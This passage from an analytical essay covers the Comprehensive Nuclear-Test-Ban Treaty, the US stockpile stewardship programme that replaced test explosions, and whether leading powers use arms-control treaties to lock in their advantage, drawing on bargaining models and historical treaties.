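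The ban gave the United States no such clear advantage over Russia. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, told a U.S. Senate hearing that Russia expected its warheads to last about ten years and was still building thousands of replacements a year. The United States had expected its warheads to last about 20 years and could no longer make new ones. The American laboratories had also argued that their highly refined designs would fare worse without testing than simpler Russian ones. Robert Barker, a former weapon designer at Livermore, told the same hearing that the Russians might be better off.

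### India's objection and the 44 states

India had championed a test ban early on, but it rejected the treaty's text. According to The Strategist's *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties*, India objected that the treaty allowed subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material but do not produce a self-sustaining chain reaction. The nuclear powers said they needed these experiments to maintain their weapons. India also led the effort to tie the treaty to a commitment to disarm, which the nuclear powers would not make.

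India had a strong case that the ban would lock in the older nuclear powers' lead. As in 1963, the same rule was harder on newcomers. Subcritical experiments and simulations are much more useful to a country that can compare them with hundreds of past explosions. The ban would let the older powers keep their tested designs indefinitely and prevent India, which had tested only once, from catching up.

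India blocked consensus on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in Geneva, so supporters took the treaty to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996. It opened for signature two weeks later. The treaty sets up a worldwide network of monitoring stations and provides for on-site inspections to verify the ban.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot come into force until 44 named states have ratified it. India is one of them, so its refusal alone is enough to block the treaty. By August 2016, 36 had ratified. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed. Russia, which ratified in 2000, withdrew its ratification in 2023.

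The rule protects each country from being bound before its rivals are, but it also lets any holdout block the treaty. India tested again in May 1998, 20 months after the treaty opened for signature, and Pakistan followed within weeks.

### The Senate says no

Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997. The Republican majority held it up for two years and then agreed to a vote at short notice, after a few days of hearings. By then Senator Jon Kyl had quietly collected commitments from fellow Republicans to vote against it. On 13 October 1999 the treaty received 48 of the 67 votes it needed, with 51 against.

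Opponents made three main arguments. The first was that confidence in American warheads would inevitably decline. Schlesinger told the U.S. Senate in 1997 that the country would one day depend on engineers who had never designed or tested a weapon, which he called an "extended unlearning curve". He accepted that this might matter little to a country that needed only to deter attacks on itself. But the United States had also promised to protect NATO members and Japan, and allies who doubted its weapons might build their own.

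Supporters answered that the people responsible for the warheads were still certifying them. Senator Carl Levin pointed out that the issue was whether confidence in the warheads was adequate without tests, since nobody denied that testing would increase it.

Opponents also argued that other countries would cheat. Paul Robinson, director of the Sandia weapons laboratory, testified that the United States would be at an "intolerable disadvantage" if it kept strictly to zero yield while others tested just below the limit of detection (National Institute for Public Policy, 2025). Tarter expected the treaty's monitoring network to identify ordinary explosions of about one kiloton or more with high confidence. A test of 500 tons can show whether boosting has begun, so some tests useful to a cheat would be hard to identify. But a cheat would probably need several such tests, and each would add to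 the risk of being caught. In 2002 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences concluded that rivals could not make significant advances with tests too small to detect.

The third dispute was over proliferation. Schlesinger and Barker doubted that American testing had any influence on Iraq, North Korea, India or Pakistan, and Hecker privately agreed. Levin replied that the other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would not have extended it indefinitely in 1995 without the prospect of a test ban. Barker disagreed, but the nuclear powers promised a test ban at the conference that approved the extension, which suggests that the other members attached some value to a ban.

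The laboratory directors' lukewarm support also hurt the treaty. Robinson opposed it outright, and in Hecker's view the other two did not distance themselves clearly enough from Robinson. Senators got the impression that all three opposed it.

### Was stewardship the cause or the price?

Levin said the stewardship programme had "enabled the President to decide" on a zero-yield treaty. Others thought the government had decided for different reasons and offered the laboratories the programme in return for their consent.

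The order of events favours the second view. Congress stopped the tests in 1992, and Clinton declined to resume them in July 1993, before there was a stewardship programme to rely on. Hecker wrote that after the 1992 halt he told his staff to start planning for work without tests. Congress had already ordered a programme in the late 1980s to make the stockpile less dependent on testing. But that programme was supposed to check its methods against continuing tests, and in 1993 President Bush reported that even the remaining tests would not make those methods good enough to replace testing.

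The reasons officials gave for the ban also had little to do with new technology. Clinton's 1993 statement was about proliferation, as were five of the seven reasons to ratify that the White House later listed, according to a U.S. Senate hearing.

There is also direct evidence of a bargain. In an account published 26 years after O'Leary's 1993 meeting, von Hippel recalled the director of Sandia saying in effect that if the laboratories received as much money for not testing as they had for testing, "we could see it your way". This is one participant's memory, but the budgets are consistent with it. The White House set a minimum of $3.6 billion a year for the weapons programme, and each director named a facility he considered essential to his support for a ban. Livermore's was a giant laser that cost $3.5 billion. Florick suspected that the programme, which he put at $70 billion over 20 years,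 was partly a way to keep the Energy Department and Livermore in business.

The directors had technical reasons to prefer stewardship to the limited testing they were likely to get. Hecker feared that a laboratory conducting only one or two tests a year would lose its best scientists and be unable to solve a serious problem when one appeared. Drell and colleagues also ranked stewardship above small tests. Still, Hecker told officials not to present him as a supporter of the treaty, and both he and Tarter wrote in 1997 that their views on the value of testing had not fundamentally changed.

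The laboratory directors' consent still mattered. In 1995 General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked them whether they absolutely had to test to keep the weapons safe and reliable. Hecker answered that he could not say tests were absolutely necessary, but he also could not promise that the weapons would stay reliable without them. He believed that if the directors had said yes, Shalikashvili would have recommended testing. Carter had given up his treaty when he received similar advice.

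Stewardship therefore does not explain why the United States stopped testing, but it probably helps explain why the military and the laboratories accepted a permanent ban three years later. They relied on a forecast, since most of the new machines were still up to ten years away.

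## How simulation replaced test explosions, and whether it worked

Before 1992, American weapon designers drew up a warhead, exploded versions of it under the Nevada desert, and used the results in the next design. Congress established stockpile stewardship in the defence authorisation act for 1994, with the narrower aim of maintaining existing warheads.

### What a test used to show

A test explosion showed whether all the parts of a design worked together and where the designers' calculations were wrong. It also showed which designers were good at their job. George Miller, a senior manager at Livermore, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decline of the Nuclear Stockpile* (2000) that the laboratories promoted designers, including him, for conducting successful tests.

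Tests revealed much less about warheads in storage. *Stockpile Stewardship Considerations*, part of a 2002 National Academies review, reports that most tests were for developing new designs, and that only a small fraction of the designs tested were identical to ones that entered service. In the last decade of testing, the laboratories exploded about one stockpile weapon a year, and all but two of these were newly made. At that rate, testing each of the 24 types in service at the height of the Cold War once would have taken 24 years.

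The review concluded that testing had never provided a statistical basis for confidence. The laboratories had always relied on inspection to find problems in stored weapons. The failures that supporters of testing cited had all appeared within three years of a weapon entering service. This is only partly reassuring about warheads that are now several decades old, because in the past the military usually retired weapons before they aged much.

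### Checking a warhead without exploding it

The Department of Energy (2015), which owns the weapons laboratories, says its scientists divided a weapon's operation into a sequence of steps. They study each step with computer models and experiments, then combine the steps in a large simulation.

The work starts with inspection. A modern American warhead has about 6,000 parts, and a test ban affects only the nuclear ones. Engineers can test the rest freely, and they fly some warheads on missiles and aircraft with instruments in place of the nuclear parts. At the time of the 2002 review, the laboratories chose 21 or 22 warheads of each type at random every two years and took them apart.

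The sample size of 22 was chosen to give a 90% chance of finding any flaw that affects at least a tenth of the warheads of one type. If exactly a tenth have the flaw, the chance that the sample contains none of them is 0.9²², or about 10%. A sample of 22 would miss a rarer flaw, present in 2% of warheads, about 64% of the time, and five samples in a row would all miss it about 11% of the time.

Scientists then use computer models to judge whether a flaw matters. They check the models against data from more than 1,000 past tests, which the laboratories began entering into data banks in the 1990s. A model that reproduces old results, including those that surprised the designers, deserves some trust. But scientists can adjust a model until it fits results they already know, so they need new experiments to test its predictions.

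None of these experiments is a nuclear explosion of the kind the treaty bans. At Los Alamos, two powerful X-ray machines photograph a mock primary while explosives crush it, with another material in place of the plutonium. Subcritical experiments in Nevada use real plutonium. To study the later stages of an explosion, scientists use the giant laser at Livermore and an electrical machine at Sandia to produce extreme heat and pressure in tiny samples.

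The laboratories replace worn-out parts in life-extension programmes, which are meant to keep a weapon in service for another 20 to 30 years. Each year the laboratory directors and the head of Strategic Command, which would carry out a nuclear attack, report whether the weapons need a test explosion. The government had completed 19 of these assessments by 2015.

Computing was perhaps the hardest part. The Department of Energy estimated that a good enough simulation needed computers about 10,000 times as powerful as the best of the day, and a million times as powerful as those the laboratories normally used. David Cooper, who ran computing at Livermore and had worked on the Apollo moon programme, said in 2000 that NASA's computing problems had been "a slam dunk" in comparison.

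| Year | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 1996 | First computer to reach one teraflop (a trillion calculations a second); first yearly assessment letters |
| 1997 | First subcritical experiment |
| 2005 | First 100-teraflop computer |
| 2008 | Second X-ray beam at Los Alamos |
| 2009 | Livermore laser passes one megajoule |
| 2012 | Computing reaches 25,000 teraflops |

The growth from 1 to 25,000 teraflops in 16 years means that computing power doubled about every 13 months.

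### Margin and uncertainty

The laboratories express their confidence in a warhead by comparing a margin with its uncertainty. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) defines the margin, M, as the difference between the best estimate of some quantity and the threshold it must reach for the weapon to work. The uncertainty, U, is how far off the estimate and the threshold could be. Confidence is high when M/U is well above one, and lower when it is near or below one.

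Suppose a warhead's primary must release at least 50 units of energy to set off the second stage, and the models predict it will release 80. The margin (M) is 30. If the uncertainty (U) is 10, M/U is 3.

Twenty years later, ageing has lowered the prediction to 74, and a replacement part that differs slightly from the original has raised the uncertainty to 20. M/U is now 24/20, or 1.2. The laboratory has much less reason to be sure that the weapon would work, even though nothing has failed. It could replace the primary's boost gas more often, which might bring the prediction back to 80, and run experiments that cut the uncertainty to 12. M/U would then be 30/12, or 2.5.

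The ratio still depends on judgement, because scientists estimate the uncertainty partly with the same models whose accuracy is in question. Neither number in the ratio accounts for problems that nobody has thought of. The Council found that the ratio was relatively high for some American weapons and relatively low for others.

### Costs and delays

By 2000 the stewardship programme cost $4.5 billion a year. The laboratory directors said it would fail without steady funding, and they were badly shaken when members of the House of Representatives tried to cut $600 million from the 2000 budget.

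The largest machines were late and over budget. In 2000 the Livermore laser, which was supposed to cost $1.2 billion, was already nearly two years behind schedule and more than $200 million over budget. It eventually cost $3.5 billion. Its main purpose was to achieve fusion ignition, in which the fuel releases more energy than the laser delivers to it, and it first did so in December 2022. The second X-ray beam at Los Alamos was due in 2002 but arrived in 2008.

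These delays probably did less damage than one would expect from the figures. The 2002 review had warned against making confidence in the warheads depend on the big machines. It ranked inspection and the ability to make replacement parts above them, and raised the concern that the machines would take money from both.

That worry was reasonable, because ordinary maintenance did suffer. Funding for inspections fell from $195 million in 2007 to $158 million in 2009, before the government raised it again. In 2012 the National Research Council found that recent inspections had not produced the data needed for future studies of ageing. Some production plants were 50 years old, and budget pressure had delayed their replacements.

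### Evidence that it worked

The United States has not exploded a warhead since 1992, so the evidence that the old ones still work is indirect. The first National Academies panel, in 2002, thought there were better technical grounds for confidence in the warheads than when testing stopped. Ten years later, the second panel found the laboratories' abilities "better now than anticipated" and judged that they could maintain the weapons without tests for the foreseeable future. Both panels said this depended on having enough money and skilled people.

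The best single result concerns plutonium, which is slowly damaged by its own radiation. In 2002 scientists estimated that a pit, the plutonium core of a primary, would last more than 50 years. The laboratories then studied old plutonium and artificially aged samples. The JASON group reviewed this work in 2007 and set a minimum life of 85 to 100 years. A pit made in 1989, when the United States stopped producing new weapons, would not reach 85 until 2074. The laboratories found no critical problem but wanted more work on corrosion and some other effects.

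Making other parts again was harder. The W76, a submarine warhead, contains a material called Fogbank that the United States made in the 1980s and later stopped producing. When the laboratories needed more for the W76's life extension, they had to requalify the production process, which took substantial effort and was finished in 2008. They solved the problem without a test explosion, but it shows how quickly a country can lose a manufacturing skill it isn't using.

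The Department of Energy went further in 2015, saying that stewardship had provided more detailed knowledge than test explosions could have. This is plausible for individual steps, since scientists can repeat a laboratory experiment many times and measure it more precisely than a nuclear explosion. But the department said this while marking an anniversary of its own programme, and only a test explosion shows the whole weapon working.

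The yearly assessments are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Nineteen assessments without a call for testing are what one would expect if the weapons were sound, but also if directors were reluctant to deliver bad news, as Hecker had warned they might be. Tarter said in 2000 that the question was whether the laboratories could "keep from fooling ourselves about how good we are". He thought they could, but only with the new facilities.

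### Do the warheads drift from their tested designs?

Critics argue that a warhead gradually becomes a different object from the one the laboratories tested. When a supplier stops making an adhesive or safety rules forbid a solvent, engineers find substitutes. Several such changes might together cause a problem even if each may be harmless alone. One Livermore designer said that having to remake major parts with modern processes, without testing them, could push the laboratories "out of our comfort zone".

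The 2002 panel agreed that small changes could add up, but expected this to take decades because the designs tolerate small variations. It recommended that engineers make only strictly necessary changes, document them, and have outsiders review their cumulative effect.

By 2012 the government was considering larger changes, such as putting nuclear parts from one tested design into another to improve safety. The second panel thought this could work, but warned that some proposed improvements might require more scientific understanding than anyone had. The critics' argument is therefore stronger against a programme that keeps improving its weapons than against one that only copies them.

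The small number of weapon types makes an undetected flaw more serious. The stockpile had seven essential types in 2000. If each type made up an equal share, a flaw in one would affect 14% of the stockpile, compared with 4% when there were 24 types.

Critics also expected expertise to fade. A Los Alamos scientist compared the work to walking an obstacle course in the dark when the last glimpse of light was a flash of lightning in 1992. Archivists who filmed interviews with older designers were surprised by how much knowledge had been passed down almost as folklore. A designer who was 30 at the last test in 1992 would be 64 in 2026, so few people with testing experience can still be working.

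The 2002 panel replied that a shortage of new weapons to design had driven away more people than the end of testing had. It expected younger scientists to learn from the archive and from better experiments. This is a fair answer about understanding existing weapons, but the panel accepted that the laboratories could not certify new nuclear designs with the same confidence without testing them.

In 1999 Henry Kissinger and two other former officials told the Senate that the programme was too immature for anyone to judge whether it could replace testing. They had a good case, because most of the machines did not yet exist. Later reviews have largely resolved this doubt for existing designs, although the oldest warheads have not yet reached the ages at which critics expect the most trouble.

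### The testing dispute of 2025 and 2026

In late October 2025 President Trump directed the Department of War, his government's new name for the Defense Department, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the Energy Department, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons. It does so in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Some people thought Trump wanted explosions and others thought he meant missile tests, and later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not settle which he meant.

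Russia, which had withdrawn its ratification of the test ban treaty in 2023, also threatened to resume testing. Trump accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both countries deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

The most specific accusation came in February 2026, when American officials said that China had carried out a nuclear test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020 and muffled it using the cavity method that Albert Latter described in 1959. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) stresses that the treaty would allow inspections if it were in force. For now, outsiders have only distant instruments, and the association describes the data from the treaty's monitoring network and other civilian stations as inconclusive.

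An inspection might have settled the matter. The National Research Council judged in 2012 that inspectors would very likely find evidence of an explosion above about 100 tons if they knew its precise location and nobody obstructed them.

On 30 September 2026 American scientists set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to detect muffled nuclear tests, according to the NNSA (2026), the Energy Department agency that runs the weapons programme. By then the United States had taken no active steps that year towards a nuclear test, although Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, believed the White House was still exploring its options. An order to test would take time to carry out, as American policy in 2012 required only that the country be able to test within 24 to 36 months.

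Some people want tests for reasons that stewardship does not address. Bolt (2026) reports in *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear Weapons Again* that Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, wants to know how well modern technology would survive a nuclear explosion. Before 1992 the laboratories used some underground tests to study such effects on military equipment, but they were already replacing those tests with machines that produce radiation. The 2002 review found that for some effects the machines imitated the threat more accurately than the underground tests did.

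There are also proposals to reduce suspicion without waiting for the treaty. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, suggested that the United States, Russia and China let each other bring radiation detectors to their subcritical experiments. In 2026 American and Chinese officials discussed visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, an idea China raised first, according to *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) by the Singapore broadcaster CNA, which cites CNN. Guancha's *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026) adds that they also discussed test sites, but that the talks were informal and at an early stage.

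### A substitute that followers lack

A leader can safely give up an activity if it has another way to get most of the benefit and its followers do not. For example, the National Research Council thought very small nuclear tests would be of limited value to the United States, which had better tools, but could be of some use to Russia in maintaining or modernising its weapons. The United States therefore gives up less than Russia under a ban on such tests.

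A substitute for testing can make a test ban prolong the leader's advantage instead of shortening it. In the earlier illustration, the follower caught up in ten years without a treaty. A ban that cut the follower's yearly additions to 8 units and a test-dependent leader's to 1 reduced that to just under nine years. If a substitute lets the leader keep adding 3 units a year, the gap of 60 closes by only 5 a year, and catching up takes twelve years, two more than without a treaty.

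Stewardship only partly fits this pattern. The United States stopped testing before the substitute was ready, and other nuclear powers have also kept their weapons working without tests. Several of them still made new warheads in 2000, so they had less need to study how old ones age. The United States had closed most of its production plants, which is partly why it needed a more elaborate substitute.

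The United States also had less left to learn from testing. According to the 2002 review, progress in weapon design had levelled off by the early 1980s, as the designs the military wanted approached physical limits. A substitute that could preserve those designs but not certify new ones was therefore good enough, which it would not have been if the United States had still expected large gains from each new generation of weapons.

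Computers are the easiest part of the American advantage to copy, because a rival can build better ones without breaking a test ban. But the rival cannot lawfully add to its record of test explosions, and China's record is far shorter than America's. *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025) reports that the experts agreed other countries would follow if the United States resumed full tests, and would get a chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge.

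## Do declining leaders use arms control to lock in their lead?

If new nuclear tests would help America's rivals catch up, a test ban helps keep them behind. Weaker powers have often objected to treaties on these grounds, as Molotov did to the Baruch Plan in 1946 and India did to the test ban fifty years later. The general version of their complaint is the lock-in argument, which says that leaders who are losing ground use arms control to keep an advantage they could not keep by competing. It has four premises:

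1. The leader expects to lose ground without a treaty.
2. A treaty can hold the present balance.
3. The follower will accept that balance.
4. The treaty will last long enough to be worth signing.

These conditions are hard to satisfy together. If the leader can see that it is declining, the follower usually can too, and so has a good reason to wait.

### Three purposes and four bad bargains

Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes three aims of arms control, each based on a different belief about what causes war. People who blame arms makers and other interest groups want disarmament, which would weaken those groups and reduce the number of weapons. People who blame weapons that reward striking first want stability, and would limit those weapons but not defensive ones. People who blame aggressive states want advantage, meaning treaties that keep peaceful states stronger than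 aggressive ones.

Locking in a lead is only one way to seek advantage through a treaty. A treaty can also postpone a competition until conditions improve, or move it to an area where the state is stronger, for example from the number of weapons to their quality. The Pentagon officials who came to support low limits on missile defence in 1969 wanted to postpone the competition until Congress was willing to pay for it.

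The United States also had no single motive for signing. The State Department wanted the same limits to be permanent because it thought missile defences were dangerous. Maurer argues that the compromise worked because the State Department got its limits immediately and the Pentagon kept the chance to build later.

Maurer lists four ways in which a state might sign a treaty that puts it at a disadvantage:

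- The other side tricks it.
- Its leader is politically weak and needs the popularity an agreement would bring.
- Each side gains a different advantage.
- The two sides make different forecasts, and each expects to come out ahead.

American writers worried constantly during the Cold War that the Soviet Union would trick the United States, but clear cases of deception are hard to find. Even with START's generous rules for counting bombers, Soviet analysts had worked out how many extra warheads the United States could deploy. Some observers attribute Gorbachev's concessions to his weakness at home. Maurer uses the Washington treaty as an example of the two sides gaining different advantages, because the United States got its battleship ratio and Japan got a freeze on American bases. The two sides may have left MIRVs out of the 1972 agreement because their forecasts differed. The United States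 was ahead in MIRVs, but the Soviet Union had larger missiles that could eventually carry more warheads.

### What a follower would accept

A simple bargaining model with illustrative numbers shows how much a follower might demand. Suppose the leader has 100 units of power and the follower has 40, a share of 40/140, or 0.286. Without a treaty, the follower's share stays at 0.286 for ten years, then rises permanently to 0.5. Each side gets its way in disputes in proportion to its share, and values each year 0.9 times as much as the year before.

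The average yearly value of waiting, to the follower, is

(1 − 0.9¹⁰) × 0.286 + 0.9¹⁰ × 0.5 = 0.36

Waiting also means racing, which costs money. If the race costs each side 0.05 a year, the follower gets 0.31 from racing and will accept any treaty that gives it more than 0.31. The leader gets 0.64 − 0.05 = 0.59 from racing, so it will accept any treaty that leaves the follower less than 0.41. The follower would reject a freeze at its current share of 0.286 because it gets more by racing.

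| Value of next year relative to this one | Yearly cost of racing, each side | Value of waiting to follower | Follower's minimum | Leader's maximum | Does a freeze at 0.286 work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.41 | No |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.46 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.46 | No |

In all three cases there is some treaty that both sides prefer to racing, since racing wastes money. But in two of them the leader has to let the follower improve its position. In the top row, the follower now has 40% of the leader's strength and needs at least 45% to accept a treaty. The leader would accept up to 70%, so a ratio of 5:3 (60%) would satisfy both and let the leader keep much of its lead.

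The bottom row shows that a more patient follower is harder to satisfy, and the same is true of a follower that gains steadily. If the follower's share rose gradually over the ten years, as in the earlier example where it added 10 units a year and the leader added 4, instead of jumping at the end, waiting would be worth 0.43. Racing would then have to cost more than 0.14 a year before the follower accepted a freeze. A freeze at zero, like the one the Baruch Plan offered the Soviet Union, is also hard for a follower to accept. A follower that has nothing and expects equality in ten years values waiting at 0.17, so it would not stop even at a racing cost of 0.10.

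The least a follower will accept depends on what it would cost to go without a deal. Japan was struggling to afford its building programme when it accepted 60%, and the Soviet economy was failing when Gorbachev made his largest concessions. A leader can also try to raise that cost. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to refuse any agreement on the pace of AI development that keeps it permanently in second place, and argues that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal.

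The example also shows why a treaty might not last. Suppose the follower accepts a share of 0.35, and years later its industry has grown enough to reach parity within two years of leaving. Leaving is now worth 0.47, or 0.42 after subtracting the cost of the race, so the follower leaves. To prevent this, the leader would have to limit the follower's capacity to build weapons as well as the weapons themselves, or offer better terms from time to time.

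### Inspection without exposure

Coe and Vaynman drop the bargaining example's assumption that both sides keep their promises. In their model, one state can arm and another watches it. In each round, the watching state either offers a division of whatever is in dispute or takes a costly action, such as attacking or building up its own forces. The other state chooses whether to admit monitors, whether to accept the offer, and whether to build weapons in secret.

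Without a deal, the second state builds arms because success would force the leader to offer it more. A deal offers it more in advance in return for restraint. Here too, a leader that wants a rising rival to stop has to offer concessions and be able to detect cheating.

The monitoring must do this without exposing the inspected state to attack, which was the obstacle in Iraq. If τ is again the chance of catching a secret programme in a given period, a deal requiring inspectors is possible only when

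lowest τ that deters cheating ≤ highest τ that is safe for the inspected state

Some invented numbers show how the speed of arming affects whether states can sign a treaty. Suppose complying is worth 1, a successful secret programme is worth 5, the programme costs 0.1 per period, and each side values the next period at 0.9 of this one. If the programme has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, Coe and Vaynman's condition for deterring cheating requires a chance of detection (τ) of at least 32%. If the chance of success is 20%, it requires at least 86%. Now suppose that inspections with more than a 50% chance of detecting cheating would also show the watching state how to win a war. In that case, only the slower armer can sign a treaty.

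Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, a deal would always be possible, however fast the second state could arm. With perfect monitoring, cheating would only leave both sides where they would have been without a deal. Their appendix adds that without a deal, everyone already knows the second state is arming, so it keeps inspectors out to protect itself rather than to hide the programme.

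Strong states also have weaknesses to hide. In 1932 the British Admiralty warned that inspection might reveal dangerously low stocks of war material, which the First Lord, the minister in charge of the navy, called the "bareness of the cupboard". The government feared that if the French saw how weak Britain was, they would stop trusting its promise to defend them against Germany. These concerns helped rule out limits on armies and air forces, which the powers could not check without inspectors.

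The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how negotiators can make a treaty verifiable without exposing too many other military secrets. It abolished American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, many of them on mobile launchers that satellites could lose track of. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. American officials later decided they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would learn too much about American factories and stealth technology. In the second round, they proposed inspecting a single production plant with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing details about other missiles. By then, the Soviet leadership had also decided that its military was hiding waste and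 incompetence more than real secrets.

The model explains well why some treaties needed inspectors and others did not. It explains less about how hard the sides will bargain, because the monitoring state makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Coe and Vaynman say their results depend on whether a deal would leave any gains to share, not on how the sides divide them. They also argue that a state that wants superiority should still want it as cheaply as possible, so wanting a lead cannot by itself prevent a deal. But China has long refused to discuss limits on its nuclear weapons while it is far behind, even though satellites can count missile silos. A lagging state may hold out for better terms when monitoring is not the main obstacle.

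### The treaties compared

The table compares the major treaties with the four premises. The Washington treaty has two rows because Britain led the United States, which led Japan.

| Treaty | What the leader expected without it | What the follower received | What stayed free | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1922: Britain and United States | To be outbuilt | Equality in capital ships and carriers | Number of cruisers | To end of 1936 |
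| Washington, 1922: United States and Japan | To win a race, if Congress paid | A freeze on American bases in the western Pacific | Number of cruisers, destroyers and submarines | To end of 1936 |
| London, 1930: United States and Japan | To outbuild Japan eventually | About 70% overall, with equality in submarines | Land-based aircraft, training | To end of 1936 |
| Limited test ban, 1963 | Officials disagreed | No inspectors on Soviet soil | Underground tests, number of weapons | Still in force |
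| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Less influence as the bomb spread | Restraint by neighbours, civil technology | The five powers' arsenals | Still in force |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | A growing technical lead, but little money soon | Equal number of bases | Research | 30 years |
| Interim agreement, 1972 | Continued Soviet building | 38% more missile launchers | MIRVs, bombers | Five-year term |
| INF Treaty, 1987: Soviet Union and United States | A costly race and a threat to Moscow | Equality at zero | Missiles on ships and aircraft | Until 2019 |
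| START, 1991 | A weakening Soviet Union | Mobile missiles, hope of Western aid | Missile defences, many bomber weapons | Until 2009 |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | Little more to learn from tests | An end to American tests | Simulation, subcritical experiments | Never in force |

Britain in 1922 is the clearest case of a declining leader, and it gave up its lead, accepting equality to avoid something worse. The United States also expected to lose ground in missile launchers before 1972. But in 1991 it was becoming stronger relative to its rival, and in 1996 it could stop testing partly because it was so far ahead.

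Doubt about funding explains the American cases of 1921 and around 1970 better than decline does. The United States had the industry to stay ahead, but its government doubted that Congress would fund the effort. A leader in this position has a reason to sign a treaty even if it would win an all-out race.

The treaties did not preserve the overall balance for long. Japan kept to 60% of American strength in battleships but had almost caught up in cruisers, destroyers and submarines by the end of 1933. The number of Soviet strategic warheads rose from 36% of the American number in 1972 to 71% in 1980. Both lagging powers gained mainly in areas that a treaty did not limit or where the leader did not use its full allowance.

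Lagging powers that signed treaties got something in return, and those offered too little often refused. The Soviet Union turned down a freeze in 1964, and France and China rejected the test ban in 1963. Many more states accepted unequal terms under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but most of them cared more about keeping their neighbours from getting nuclear weapons than about catching up with the superpowers.

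Leaders who seek advantage from a treaty may not need it to last forever, and sometimes they end it themselves. Japan, the lagging power, ended the Washington treaty, but the United States left the ABM Treaty once it thought its technology was ready. Maurer remarks that the US withdrawal was in some ways the natural conclusion of what the Pentagon had wanted from the start.

Vaynman (2026) suggests that political uncertainty at home, such as a change of leader or social unrest, does more than decline to bring about agreements. States that had relied on informal understandings then sign lightly monitored treaties to protect themselves, while states that had expected deception take a calculated risk on treaties with intensive verification. Gorbachev's rise to power before the INF Treaty fits this explanation well. The 1972 agreements fit less obviously, since Brezhnev had been in power for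 eight years.

### When the stronger side gave ground

*Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (Lippert, 2025) covers 29 agreements on non-nuclear forces made between rivals from 1919 to 2015. In 22, the military balance stayed the same. In the other seven, the stronger side accepted a relative loss, and in three of those it gave up superiority for equality. None left the stronger side weaker than its rival.

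The three moves to equality were the Washington treaty, the INF Treaty and the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. Britain gave up its lead in the Washington treaty. The INF Treaty also covered missiles with conventional warheads. Under the 1990 treaty, the Soviet Union and its allies removed or destroyed far more tanks, aircraft and other weapons than NATO did.

Lippert predicted that a stronger state would give ground if it was short of money and also either expected a peaceful world or thought the military balance dangerous. All four cases that met all three conditions produced a change. On Lippert's coding, the stronger side gave ground in five of the nine agreements it made while short of money, but in only two of the other 20. This suggests that money matters, but there are too few cases to prove it.

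The two exceptions were the ceasefire plan for Georgia in 2008 and the Anglo-German naval agreement of 1935. Lippert calculates that the naval agreement let Germany's fleet grow from 14% to 35% of British naval tonnage. He thinks Britain may have accepted this partly because it counted on France to help deter Germany on land.

The coding relies heavily on judgement. Lippert classes 1987 as an optimistic period, while *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) uses that year's INF Treaty as an example of a deal made when relations were tense. The sample also includes peace settlements and demilitarised islands, where the bargaining was very different from a contest between a leader and a follower. It excludes failed negotiations, so the count cannot show how often leaders tried to lock in an advantage and were refused.

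Lippert also mentions that a state may use arms control to divide its rivals, a motive that has little to do with the number of weapons. He cites work by Crawford and Vu on this "wedge" strategy but left it out of his theory because it applies to only some agreements. It was important, however, in two of the treaties in the table.

In 1963 the Joint Chiefs supported the test ban mainly because they hoped it would widen the split between the Soviet Union and China. They accepted the likely loss of a technical lead in exchange for a political gain, which is nearly the opposite of locking it in.

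In 1921 the United States made ending the Anglo-Japanese alliance part of its wider bargain. This removed up to 525,000 tons of British capital ships from a possible enemy fleet, ten times the amount in dispute over whether Japan should have 60% or 70% of US tonnage.

### Do treaties only record the balance?

Some sceptics doubt that arms control can lock in anything. Maurer cites Robert Kaufman and the strategist Colin Gray as arguing that negotiations only ratify the existing military balance. The 22 cases in which Lippert found the balance unchanged seem to support them.

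But a treaty that preserves the existing balance has a large effect if that balance was about to change. To judge the effect, we need to know what each side would have built without a treaty, which Lippert did not try to estimate. If Japan had been heading for 90% of American tonnage, holding it to 60% was a large change. If neither country could have paid for its programme, the treaty changed much less.

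The sceptics' case is reasonable on this test, because Japan probably could not have reached 90%, Soviet silo construction was already slowing in 1972, and neither superpower expected to build a large missile defence soon. It is weaker for the ships already under construction in 1921.

In *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025), David Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official (not the historian Marc Trachtenberg), repeats Gray's saying that arms control works best when it is needed least, because states that share goals can agree easily but have no reason to fear one another. He says Russia and China want to overturn the present order, so they will not sign meaningful limits that help preserve it. He also points out that the largest Soviet build-up of weapons able to attack missile silos came after the ABM Treaty.

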